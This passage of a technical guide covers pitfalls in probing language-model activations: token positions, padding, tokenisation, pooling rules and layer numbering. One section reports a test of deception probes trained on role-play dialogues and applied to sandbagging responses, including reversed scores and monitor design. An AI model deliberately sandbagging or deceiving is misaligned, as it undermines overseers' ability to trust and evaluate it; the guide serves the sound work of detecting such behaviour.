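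The attention mask is a row of ones and zeros that marks which tokens are real. Only the third rule finds the last real token under both left and right padding. The second rule is common in code written for right padding, and it fails if someone switches the tokeniser to left padding, which text generation normally needs.

A probe that reads right padding may pick up a weakened version of the signal instead of giving a clean null, because that padding can still attend to the sentence before it. With left padding, the real tokens attend to the padding if the code doesn't pass the mask. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, also need position numbers that start at the first real token.

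Truncation cuts prompts to a maximum length, and most tokenisers cut from the end by default. If the question comes after a long passage, the longest prompts lose the question, and their last token is partway through the passage. Cutting from the left can remove the instruction instead.

### Newlines

Llama 3 has one token for a single newline (198) and another for two consecutive newlines (271). Both appear in the prompt that a user printed in *two BOS token id is right?*. Code that searches for token 198 misses every blank line. Some vocabularies also have a token for a full stop followed by a newline, so adding a line break after the Paris sentence can remove the separate full-stop token that the probe was supposed to read.

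Newlines also get lost between two programs that should produce the same prompt. The blog post *Tokenization Gotchas* shows a case where the training data had the tokens [6504, 13, 32001] and the server had [6504, 32001], without the newline token 13.

Some experiments probe the newline itself. An earlier study of how a model plans rhymes reported features for the planned word at a newline. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reproduced the effect of intervening on such features in open models, but none of its probes recovered the features at the newline. It leaves open whether models above 2.6 billion parameters would show them. To judge a null result like this, readers need to know whether the code found the newline in every prompt, including those where it shares a token with other characters.

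### Reading a name at its first, middle or last token

Even with a correct index, a researcher probing a name that spans several tokens must choose which one to read. To study what information each token's activation contains, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes $p_i^{(\ell)}$ on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe takes the activation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ and predicts the token at position $t+i$, so $i=-1$ means the previous token and $i=0$ the current one. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of general text, then tested them on prompts about known subjects that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3.

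At the last token of a subject, probe accuracy for both the previous and the current token dropped sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They found the same pattern at the last token of ordinary words made of several tokens, in a test on 80,606 tokens for Llama 2. The drop was smaller at first and middle tokens, and single-token subjects kept nearly perfect information about the token before them.

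The best place to probe therefore depends on the property. At "Cal", the model has not yet processed the rest of "Calgary", so a probe can recover little about the city. Famous names may be an exception. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the Eiffel Tower before the name is finished. The model has processed the whole name only at its last token. But a probe at that token for which tokens make up the name, and perhaps for its spelling, could fail in the middle layers even though the same information was readable in earlier layers.

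"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because a failed linear probe shows only that the probe can no longer read the information. To test this another way, Morand and colleagues put the activation at a name's last token into the model as an input embedding and trained one extra vector to make the model write out the name. With no other context, Phi-2 reproduced 64% of names exactly, compared with 9% for random three-token sequences. So the last token's activation often identifies the whole name, probably as a single unit rather than a list of tokens. This does not directly contradict the erasure result, because the models were Pythia and Phi, not Llama. Averaging over the name's tokens made it easier to recover the name but harder to predict a landmark's country with a linear map.

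In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that are normally one token and copied activations between runs to see which parts of the model put the pieces back together. In Llama-2-7b, attention in layer 1 brought information from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combined the two. Two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. Twelve models showed the same two stages, but those with learned absolute position embeddings needed 5 to 10 layers. A probe on the last token can therefore miss a property of the word if it reads from too early a layer. Busigin and Pinter could not test names that are always split, because their method compares each split word with its one-token version.

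They also found that the way a word is split can change Llama 2's predictions. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same next words as for the whole word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" started a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Code can create unusual splits by accident when it tokenises two strings separately and joins the results.

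A model can do well on a task even when the probe reads tokens that nobody intended. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split the text of MMLU exam questions into tokens at random. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B, from 71.7%, and by 11.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 68.2%.

### Numbers

Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 splits them into groups of up to three digits. The year 2023 becomes "2", "0", "2", "3" in Llama 2 and "202", "3" in Llama 3, so a probe on the first token of the number reads the millennium in Llama 2 and the decade in Llama 3. In Llama 2, every year from 1000 to 1999 has the same activation at that position if the text before it is the same, so a probe there cannot tell 1850 from 1950.

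Llama 3 groups digits from the left, so the same token can stand for different amounts. The numbers 1992, 19923 and 199000 all start with the token "199", and the model can't determine the number's size until it has processed the remaining digits. Comparing models at the last digit token is usually safer, but even there a linear probe for size may miss a model's periodic code for numbers.

### Checks that take minutes

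1. **Decode the selected token for twenty examples.** Print it with its neighbours, using `repr` as for the prompts:

   ```python
   for r in rows:
       p = int(pos[r])
       print(repr(tok.decode([ids[r, p]])),
             repr(tok.decode(ids[r, max(0, p-3):p+2])))
   ```

If an error affects 10% of items, twenty random examples have an 88% chance of showing it, but at 5% the chance is only 64%. It helps to include the shortest and longest prompts and names with one, two and many tokens. If the code has access to the expected word, it can check every item.

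2. **Slice the text by its offsets.** Aflt98, in *tokenizer offset_mapping is incorrect*, prints `text[s:e]` for every token. Empty strings for ordinary words mean that the offsets are wrong.

3. **Compare batched with unbatched activations.** Run a short prompt alone, then in a batch with a much longer one, and compare the selected activations using

   $$\frac{\lVert x_{\text{batch}} - x_{\text{alone}} \rVert}{\lVert x_{\text{alone}} \rVert}.$$

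Rounding makes this ratio slightly larger than zero. The same ratio between neighbouring tokens in one prompt gives a scale for comparison. Cosine similarity is less useful here, because different tokens can also have a high cosine. This check catches padding errors, but not an index that is wrong in both runs.

4. **Assert that the prompt bytes are identical, then compare the token ids.** The byte check on the prompts is not enough here, because identical text can still give different tokens. Compare the ids just before the forward pass as well. Count the beginning-of-sequence tokens in each row, and stop if any prompt was longer than the limit before truncation.

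## Choosing the token position and the pooling rule

Even with code that reliably finds any token, the experimenter still has to decide which one to read. A probe can take the activation at a single position or one vector that combines the activations at several positions, usually by averaging them. Combining activations across positions is called pooling.

The choice of token position or pooling rule can turn a finding into a null result. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small neural-network probes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered a question correctly. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the probes' AUROC was 0.638 at the last token of the answer and 0.890 at the end of the answer's first sentence.

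### Where in a text a property appears

As the Paris sentences showed, a property can't appear before the word that decides it. *Try training token-level probes* uses pairs such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence ending in "London", which share their first ten words. The post compares several probes on Qwen2.5 0.5B. A probe on the average activation and a probe on the last token did about equally well. A probe trained on every token, each given the label of the whole answer, did badly. This is expected, because the activation for each of the ten shared words appears in the training data once labeled "true" and once labeled "false".

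A sentence sometimes becomes false only after the word that is wrong. In "The human heart has two chambers", the word "two" becomes an error only when "chambers" follows, because the sentence could have continued with "atria". A probe at "two" therefore can't detect the error, however much information about hearts the model encodes.

After the deciding word, the property often shows up at the next punctuation mark. The early evidence for this comes from a 2023 experiment in which Marks and Tegmark used patching: copying an activation from one run of a model into another run to see whether the output changes. They gave Llama 2 13B two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They saved all the activations from the Toronto prompt. Then they ran the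 Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing one activation (one position at one layer) with its saved counterpart, and measured

$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE}).$$

Three groups of activations raised this difference: those at the city name, those at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to give its answer. The last word and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so their activations can differ only because of what the model computed from the earlier text.

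Marks and Tegmark interpret this group as representing whether the statement is true. The patching results alone are also consistent with a weaker interpretation, in which these tokens only carry information about which city the sentence named and later layers do the comparison. The probes they later trained at this position support their interpretation.

The full stop was preferred to the last word because the main axes of variation at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. The full stop is the same token in every sentence, which removes that source of variation. A supervised probe could learn to ignore that variation with enough training data, but small experiments often don't have enough.

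Models don't always summarize a statement at its full stop. In Llama 2 70B, patching showed such a summary for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words. Even so, probes trained on number comparisons classified the Spanish statements with more than 95% accuracy in that model. Patching tests whether the model uses an activation, but a probe can detect information there even if the model doesn't use it, so a weak patching effect at a position is no reason to expect a null result from a probe there.

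A signal can also fade again by the end of the turn. One experimenter, who probed Gemma 2 9B on questions with the answers A and B, saw a sudden dip in the probe's accuracy at the last token position. The last three tokens that the model predicted were always the same, a closing bracket and two end-of-turn markers, and predicting them requires no information about the answer. That would explain the dip. Yet the ratio of the model's output probabilities for "A" and "B" was still accurate at the last position. If $h$ is the final activation after normalisation, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the output vectors for the two letters, then

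$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (u_A - u_B)^\top h,$$

apart from a cap that Gemma 2 places on its output scores. This is very nearly a linear readout, and it worked where the trained probe failed. The information was probably still in the last layer, so a null at that position would have been false. This is a single informal observation, but the remedy costs nothing: also read a few positions before the end-of-turn marker.

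### Last token, answer token, average or learned weights

For a response with activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, most experiments use one of these rules:

| Rule | Vector given to the probe | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $x_T$ | Whatever fades or gets overwritten after the answer |
| Answer token | $x_a$, where the response states its answer | Anything that appears only later; $a$ may also be hard to find |
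| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t$ | A signal at only a few positions |
| Learned attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t x_t$, with trained weights $\alpha_t$ | Reliability on small datasets, because there is more to fit |

The usual argument for using the last token is that it can draw on everything before it, but where a generated response ends depends on the model and the settings. Wang and colleagues capped each answer at 30 tokens. Mistral 7B usually finished soon after its first sentence, whereas Llama 3.1 8B often continued to the limit. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station was in, Llama answered "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated the claim in full sentences until the limit cut it off mid-sentence, so the limit determined which token was last.

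To fix this, they read the last token of the first sentence. They use a short rule to find the first full stop that is not part of a decimal number, an abbreviation, an initial or an ellipsis. The table gives the mean AUROC over five question-answering datasets, with the layer chosen in each case by Wang and colleagues' automatic criterion.

| Model | Last token | End of first sentence |
|---|---|---|
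| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.853 | 0.869 |

At the last token, Llama seems to represent the correctness of its answers much less clearly than Mistral does, but the gap disappears at the end of the first sentence. The last-token gap comes from a difference in when the models stop generating text, so comparing them only at that position would wrongly suggest that they differ in what they encode.

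Some of Llama's gain may not come from a better position. Cutting off the later text can't change the activation at the first full stop, because that activation depends only on the text up to that point. But it may have changed which answers counted as correct, since the later text sometimes contradicted the first sentence. A baseline that uses only the wording of the answers also improved, from 0.620 to 0.819, so the shorter text made the task easier even without activations.

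The end of the first sentence approximates the position where the model states its answer. Wang and colleagues took the idea from a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, who trained separate probes on the last token of the prompt, the last token of the response and the "exact answer" token. The exact answer token gave the best results, but finding it requires either the correct answer or a second language model. The last prompt token has a more basic limitation, because a probe there cannot tell right answers from wrong answers to the same question. If the model answers a question ten times and gets it right six times, the activation at the end of the prompt is the same all ten times.

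A fixed answer format makes the answer easy to find. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate a person's responsibility or blame for a bad outcome as "high", "medium", "low" or "no". Their code located the rating in the response and read the activation one position earlier, which predicts the rating. The activation at the rating also contains the embedding of the chosen word, which a probe could partly rely on.

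From this position, linear probes recovered whether the person had acted intentionally and whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) approaching 90% in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. Whether the person could have foreseen the outcome was harder to recover. However, the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a rating, so the text just before the rating may have said outright that the act was intentional. Yu and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier based on the words of the scenario, which does not cover the words of the reasoning.

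### How averaging dilutes a signal

Averaging avoids having to find the right token, at the price of mixing it with all the others. Suppose that a property $y \in \{-1, +1\}$ shifts the activation by $y\,a$ at $k$ of the $T$ tokens in a response and has no effect elsewhere. Write $m_t = 1$ for the tokens that carry the signal, $m_t = 0$ for the rest, and $n_t$ for everything else in the activation. Then

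$$x_t = m_t\, y\, a + n_t, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t = \frac{k}{T}\, y\, a + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t .$$

Mean pooling reduces the distance between the two class means from $2\lVert a\rVert$ to $2\lVert a\rVert\, k/T$ when $k$ of the $T$ tokens carry the signal. If 4 tokens out of 100 carry it, 4% of the distance is left.

Averaging also reduces the noise, however, so the effect on the AUROC depends on how similar the noise is from token to token. Let the noise along $a$ have the same standard deviation at every token, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the noise at any two tokens of one response. The signal-to-noise ratio of the average, relative to that of a single signal-carrying token, is

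$$r = \frac{k/T}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/T}} .$$

With independent noise ($\rho = 0$), $r$ is $k/\sqrt{T}$, so averaging helps whenever more than $\sqrt{T}$ tokens carry the signal. If the noise is the same at every token ($\rho = 1$), averaging does not reduce it, and $r$ is $k/T$. Real text lies between these cases, since topic and style affect all of a response's tokens.

If the noise is Gaussian, averaging changes a single-token AUROC of $A$ to $\Phi\big(r\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table covers the case where four tokens carry the signal and reading one of them gives an AUROC of 0.95.

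| Response length | Signal left | AUROC, $\rho = 0$ | AUROC, $\rho = 0.3$ | AUROC, $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 40% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 100 tokens | 4% | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 400 tokens | 1% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The table assumes a fixed probe direction, but a trained probe can do better by using other directions to cancel some of the shared noise. Even so, with a moderate correlation, a signal that is nearly perfect at four tokens looks like a null result in a 100-token response.

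Averaging across tokens does little harm when the signal is present at many positions. The probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* detect whether an earlier step in a chain of arithmetic contains a planted error. In all five model configurations, the best AUROC was between 0.98 and 1 with either the last token or the mean, and the two scores never differed by more than 0.005. One likely reason is that the wrong number affects how the model processes much of the text after it.

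A mean-pooled probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model computes. At layer 0 the activations are token embeddings, so in models that don't add position vectors there, their average depends only on which words the text contains and how often. The last token at layer 0 carries no such information if every prompt ends the same way, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* accordingly reports an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for it in every model. A mean-pooled probe at layer 0 is therefore a check on how much of a score comes from vocabulary alone.

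Averaging can also encode text length in the pooled activation. If the average over $T$ tokens includes the beginning-of-sequence token, that token's large, constant activation $b$ contributes $b/T$, which is larger for short texts. If true responses tend to be shorter than false ones, a probe can use this difference to classify them by length. Excluding special tokens from the average prevents this, although other differences related to length may remain.

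### Letting the probe choose

An attention probe learns which tokens to read. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a version with several heads, each of which computes

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top x_t + c\,t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(q^\top x_s + c\,s)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, v^\top x_t .$$

The vector $q$ determines which tokens get weight, $c$ favours early or late positions, and $v$ acts as an ordinary linear probe. The probe's output is the sum over its heads. With $q = 0$ and $c = 0$, a head takes the plain average. As $c$ grows, the head's weight concentrates on the last token. An attention probe can therefore match both of these simpler rules in principle.

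EleutherAI compared mean probes with last-token probes at three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Mean probes generally did better on one collection of datasets, which included news topics, banking queries and jailbreak prompts, while last-token probes generally did better on another, taken from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A researcher who always used the same rule would have underestimated the signal in one of the collections.

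Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes on the first collection. On the second, they were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though attention probes can imitate last-token probes. This is probably because they are harder to fit. For a yes-or-no property, an eight-head probe has about 16 times as many weights as a linear probe, and it has to be trained by gradient descent, which may not reach the best solution from its starting point. The training method also affected simple probes, as mean probes scored higher with the L-BFGS optimiser than with AdamW.

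EleutherAI also cites a 2025 study by McKenzie and colleagues, in which last-token probes did worse than every kind of pooling. That study used different datasets, optimisers and settings, so the conflicting results may both be right. Because results can differ this way, a null result under one pooling rule is weak evidence about the others.

If individual tokens are labelled, the experimenter can train a probe without pooling. *Try training token-level probes* used a language model to mark the words that made each answer false, then trained a probe on single tokens. On held-out answers, the probe mostly responded only to the words that made them false. It also classified whole answers better than the mean probe, using about 100 labelled answers where the mean probe used more than 600. The two probes had different test sets, so part of the difference may be due to luck. A quick trial on sentences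 in another format gave mostly negative results.

### One model, two pooling rules

A 2026 test on Llama 3.2 3B shows how much the pooling rule can change the result when the model and the texts stay the same. It followed a puzzling experiment in which a researcher trained probes on honest and deceptive role-play dialogues and tested them on sandbagging responses. Both datasets came from Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, and the probed models read the responses but had not written them. On five models, the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, meaning the probes consistently ranked honest responses as more deceptive than the sandbagging ones.

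The researcher suspected the averaging. The role-play responses were free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses had a rigid multiple-choice structure with protocol tags, and averaging over the whole response mixes that structure into the vector. To test this, the follow-up compared averaging over the whole response with averaging over only the last four tokens. It also compared the original responses with a fixed template, a single sentence that stated only the selected answer.

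The researcher did exploratory runs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and chose four tokens based on the Llama run. The researcher then fixed the protocol and moved to Llama 3.2 3B, which was in the original study but not in the exploratory runs. For each pooling rule, the researcher trained a separate logistic regression probe on 287 role-play responses, using activations from about a quarter of the way through the model. After confirming that the pipeline still reproduced its earlier score, the researcher tested both probes on 912 responses from the sandbagging dataset, each in its original form and in the template.

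| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

On the original responses, one rule gives a strongly reversed ranking and the other gives a weak ranking in the right direction. The template raises the first rule's score and lowers the second's, so the first ends up higher. The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448, from resampling the 912 responses).

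The researcher later found an error in the training data. Some role-play examples supplied the beginning of the assistant's reply, but the code opened a new assistant message instead of continuing that reply. After the correction, switching from the original text to the template raised the whole-response score from 0.218 to 0.419 and lowered the last-four score from 0.570 to 0.376. The difference between these two changes was 0.395, compared with 0.400 before the correction, so the error didn't cause the pattern.

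It is less clear which change caused the effect, because the template removes the tags, the reasoning and most of the length, and also moves the answer. The tags alone are probably not responsible, because removing only them made no meaningful difference to the whole-response scores in the exploratory runs. On Gemma 2 9B, even the full template barely changed the whole-response score, so the effect may be specific to Llama models. The interval of 0.350 to 0.448 also treats the trained probes as fixed, although a different set of 287 training examples might have produced different probes.

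Low scores in the template column don't count as false nulls. The labels describe the original responses, but the template omits the reasoning that justified those labels. A sentence that only names an answer may contain no sign of deception for a probe to find.

### An AUROC far below 0.5

With 912 responses divided evenly between the classes, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.019, so 0.221 is almost 15 standard deviations below chance. Something in the activations is strongly related to the labels. The probe has the direction of the relationship backwards, which makes the result easy to mistake for a failure to find anything.

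A probe can do worse than chance when it relies on a feature whose relationship to the label changes between the training and test data. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is "France", which makes the sentence false. Across their negated city statements, the correlation between truth and the probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the text was −0.63, and across negated translations it was −0.89. The likelihood probe had found a real feature, but it classified truth worse than chance on datasets like these because that feature was negatively correlated with truth.

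A related reversal occurred with number comparisons. In Llama 2 13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction, so a probe trained on one set would rank the other backwards. In Llama 2 70B, both sets separated along a common direction. A reversal in a small model can therefore disappear in a larger one from the same family without any change to the probing code.

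Where the reversal occurs narrows down its cause. If the AUROC is far below 0.5 on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, the first causes to check are swapped labels and a random split that separates near-identical pairs, which is the fault Yen found. If the probe does well on those examples and is reversed only on new data, as Jayabahu's truth probe was with the rival, the relationship between a feature and the label has probably changed.

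A reversed signal may not reflect the property of interest. In the pooling test, a score based only on which dataset each question came from reached 0.946, because most questions from one dataset had deceptive responses and most from the other had honest ones. The probe could therefore have detected the dataset rather than deception. The same pattern of changes appeared within each dataset, which counts against that explanation, but one dataset had only 21 deceptive responses and the other only 29 honest ones.

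Flipping the probe's sign would raise the score from 0.221 to 0.779, but the experimenter would have used the test labels to choose the sign, and the flipped probe would now get the role-play dialogues wrong. A monitor needs a single sign that works on both kinds of text. It is better to refit the probe on some labelled examples of the new data and test it on the rest. If the refitted probe scores well, the activations separate the classes, and the original probe had learned a direction that doesn't transfer.

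The test has to be two-sided from the start to avoid recording reversals as nulls. With 20 examples per class, a score is then notable if it is above 0.68 or below 0.32, instead of only above 0.65.

### Sweeping the positions

The most direct way to find out whether a null comes from the choice of position is to fit a probe at every plausible position and plot the scores. Raw token indices are a poor horizontal axis, so it is better to line the texts up by landmarks:

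1. the token before the deciding word;
2. the last token of the deciding word;
3. the next punctuation mark;
4. the last token of the user's text;
5. the last token of the prompt, after any role markers;
6. the token that predicts the answer, and the answer itself;
7. the end of the first sentence of the response;
8. the last ordinary token, and the end-of-turn marker.

A bare city sentence has only the first three landmarks. A useful plot shows the AUROC of a new probe at each landmark, fit on the same training texts and tested on the same held-out texts, with one curve for each of several layers. A second set of curves shows a fixed probe, trained at the best position and applied unchanged to all the others. A horizontal line marks the mean-pooled score, and shading marks the range that probes reach with shuffled labels. If some texts lack a landmark, the plot should also give the number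 of texts under each point, since a curve that rises where half the texts have dropped out may reflect which texts are left.

The token before the deciding word is a built-in control, because complete pairs have to score exactly 0.5 there.

| What the plot shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Above chance before the deciding word | The prompts give away the label, or the index is wrong |
| A peak at the punctuation mark and a fall towards the end | The model encodes the property, but a last-token probe could miss it |
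| A high peak, with the mean-pooled line near chance | Averaging has diluted the signal |
| Refitted probes high, fixed probe near chance | The information is still there, along a different direction |
| Fixed probe far below 0.5 | The direction has reversed between positions |
| A spike at one position and one layer only | Possibly luck, especially with many positions and few texts |
| Every curve within the shuffled-label range | The choice of position probably isn't the cause of the null |

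The width of a peak shows whether dilution could plausibly explain a null from the mean-pooled probe. If the score is high at about 5 tokens and the average response has 200, averaging leaves $k/T = 2.5\%$ of the signal, so a null is unsurprising. If the score is high at 150 of the 200 tokens, dilution cannot explain the null, and the pooling code is worth checking for padding or special tokens in the average.

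The highest score in a sweep is too optimistic because it is the best of many tries, so the final score has to come from texts that were not used to choose the position. Flat curves rule out only the positions and layers plotted. For example, a sweep over eight landmarks at the last layer can miss a property that is readable at the full stop in a middle layer.

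## Reading out the activations: layer numbering, hook points and numerical precision

A plot of scores by layer is useful only if the experimenter knows which layer each point comes from, and libraries and papers number layers differently. When a direction is applied one layer away from where it was fitted, it keeps almost all of its performance in some parts of a model but loses nearly all of it in others.

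### What "layer 12" can mean

Hugging Face's Transformers library returns the activations of all layers as `hidden_states`, with the embedding at index 0, so in Qwen2.5 1.5B `hidden_states[12]` is the residual stream after 12 blocks. The list of blocks also starts from zero, so `layers[12]` is the thirteenth block, and a PyTorch hook (a function that runs whenever a module produces its output) on that block gets the same activations as `hidden_states[13]`.

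TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations, numbers blocks from zero in its hook names. An example in TransformerLens' *The Hook System* uses `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 5, which is the sixth block. An example in Smithery's *transformer lens interpretability* uses the stream before a block instead. It loads a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many features) for GPT-2 at `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, using the sparse autoencoder library SAELens. Someone who records this as "layer 8" and then hooks the output of block 8 will get activations from one block too late.

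The table converts between the conventions for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The newer TransformerLens names come from TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*.

| Place in the model | `hidden_states` index | PyTorch hook on a block's output | TransformerLens, newer | TransformerLens, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | | `blocks.0.hook_in` | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` |
| After 12 blocks | 12 | `layers[11]` | `blocks.11.hook_out` | `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` |
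| Inside the 13th block, after attention | not returned | | `blocks.12.ln2.hook_in` | `blocks.12.hook_resid_mid` |
| After 13 blocks | 13 | `layers[12]` | `blocks.12.hook_out` | `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` |
| After all 28 blocks | not returned | `layers[27]` | `blocks.27.hook_out` | `blocks.27.hook_resid_post` |
| After the final normalisation | 28 | | `ln_final.hook_out` | `ln_final.hook_normalized` |

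The last two rows are easy to confuse. Most models normalise the residual stream once more before they predict a token, and for Qwen2.5, Llama and GPT-2 the last entry of `hidden_states` comes after that step. In the forum thread *Last layer hidden state*, a user who got 13 states from GPT-2's 12 blocks asks whether the last one comes before or after the normalisation. Hugging Face warns that this differs between models, so `hidden_states[-1]` may not match the output named `last_hidden_state`.

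It takes a few lines of code to settle both questions for the installed version:

```python
saved = {}
def save(module, args, output):
    saved["x"] = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output

handle = model.model.layers[11].register_forward_hook(save)
out = model(**batch, output_hidden_states=True)
handle.remove()

same = [torch.equal(saved["x"], h) for h in out.hidden_states]
print(len(same), same.index(True))                      # 29 and 12
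print((model.lm_head(out.hidden_states[-1]) - out.logits).abs().max())
```

If the last number is zero or close to it, the output matrix turns the last state directly into the model's predictions, so that state is already normalised.

The third line tests for a tuple because, in many older versions of the library, a block returned a tuple with the activations as its first element. The current pattern, shown in *model output tracing*, passes each block's output straight to the next as a single tensor. Old hook code that always takes `output[0]` then gets only the first prompt in the batch. Printing the shape reveals this error.

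TransformerLens' page on the newer hook names lists `attn.hook_out` twice, as the residual stream after attention and as the attention output. The first is $u_t^{(\ell)}$, and the second is only the term $\mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}$ that the block adds to the stream. A probe on the added term can miss everything that earlier blocks wrote to the stream. Subtracting `hook_in` from the stream after attention should give the attention output in Qwen2.5, which makes it possible to tell the two apart.

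Papers also number layers inconsistently. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026), layer 0 is the embedding, before any attention. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) numbers attention heads by block, so its layer-0 heads have already brought in information from other tokens. An above-chance score at "layer 0" of the last token would be alarming under the first numbering but ordinary under the second.

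Layers can also be mixed up in saved results. Noël found two published score files in which the layer and item axes were swapped relative to the other files, so the layer counts didn't match those of the named models. The published figure could be reproduced from the files as stored, but not after swapping the axes back. The sign of the published relationship with model size depended on which axis order was right.

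### Applying a direction one layer off

A layer-numbering error does the most harm when the experimenter reuses an existing direction, such as one from a published file or an earlier run. If the experimenter refits the probe at the wrong index, the score is off only by the difference between two neighbouring layers' scores.

Write $\theta_\ell$ for the difference between the class means after $\ell$ blocks. The next block adds its own difference $\delta$, so

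$$\theta_{\ell+1} = \theta_\ell + \delta .$$

If the noise is Gaussian and equally large in every direction, a direction at angle $\varphi$ to the correct one lowers the AUROC from $A$ to $A'$ by the same formula as averaging, with $\cos\varphi$ in place of $r$:

$$A' = \Phi\big(\cos\varphi \;\Phi^{-1}(A)\big).$$

The table applies this to a direction fitted at one index and used at the next, where the correct direction would score 0.90. The lengths are made up, and $\delta$ is at right angles to $\theta_\ell$.

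| Where the error occurs | Length of $\theta_\ell$ | Length of $\delta$ | $\cos\varphi$ | AUROC with the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | 1 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Early layers, where the property is being built | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Embedding of a token that is the same in every prompt | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0.50 |

Nobody would notice a layer-numbering error in the middle of the model, but in the early layers it turns a strong signal into a null result on a small test set. The embedding of the full stop does not differ between classes, so the "direction" there is zero or rounding noise.

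Noël reported a correlation of 0.89 between his evaluation directions at adjacent layers. By the formula, that would lower 0.90 only to 0.87. For layers further apart, the correlation also fell more slowly than a constant loss of 11% per layer would imply. But real noise is larger in some directions than in others, and an old direction that picks up a lot of it will do worse than the formula predicts.

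The step from index 27 to 28 is different, because it covers the last block and the final normalisation together. In Qwen2.5 the normalisation is

$$\hat h = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $g$ holds one learned factor per coordinate. Dividing by the root changes each vector's length, so a cut-off chosen before the normalisation no longer fits after it. Multiplying by $g$ also turns the direction. With two coordinates and $g = (5, 0.2)$, a class difference of $(1, 1)$ becomes proportional to $(5, 0.2)$, and the cosine between the two is 0.73, even before counting the last block's own contribution.

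### Reading a layer profile

A layer profile gives the scores of probes fitted separately at each layer. Leung made two profiles for Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 blocks, by averaging the activations over tokens and fitting a logistic regression at each of the 27 points.

The first probe classified sentences containing positive or negative adjectives. None of the test adjectives appeared in the training set, yet accuracy was 1.000 at the embedding and stayed there for most of the model. Words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so the probe could classify the sentences without any computation from the blocks.

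The second task added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive. An average of embeddings ignores word order, so a linear probe on that average cannot score "wonderful" above "terrible" in plain sentences and below it in negated ones, as the task requires. Accuracy at the embedding was 0.500. At layers 1 to 7 it was 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98, and from layer 8 onward it was 1.000.

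With 64 test sentences, the 0.56 accuracy at layer 3 is only about one standard error above chance. An experimenter who had probed only that layer would have recorded a null result, even though accuracy reached 0.97 at layer 6. An off-by-one error in the layer number would have made no difference beyond layer 8.

When a probe scores well from layer 0 onward, the words alone usually reveal the label. Aamir and Bin Adil saw signs of this when they probed for whether a model was about to give up a correct answer after a user objected. In Qwen2.5 7B, 57.1% of the heads in the first block scored above their own shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the model. The first block can't yet encode what the model will do, so those heads probably picked up differences in how the user's objection was worded. Such a task also can't reveal that a pipeline is reading the wrong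 layer, because probes score well at every layer.

A late rise in the probe's score has two common explanations. The model may work out the property only near the end, or the probe may be reading the word the model is about to output. Comparing the probe with the output probabilities of the answer words helps distinguish these. If the score jumps only at the last index, the final normalisation could be the cause.

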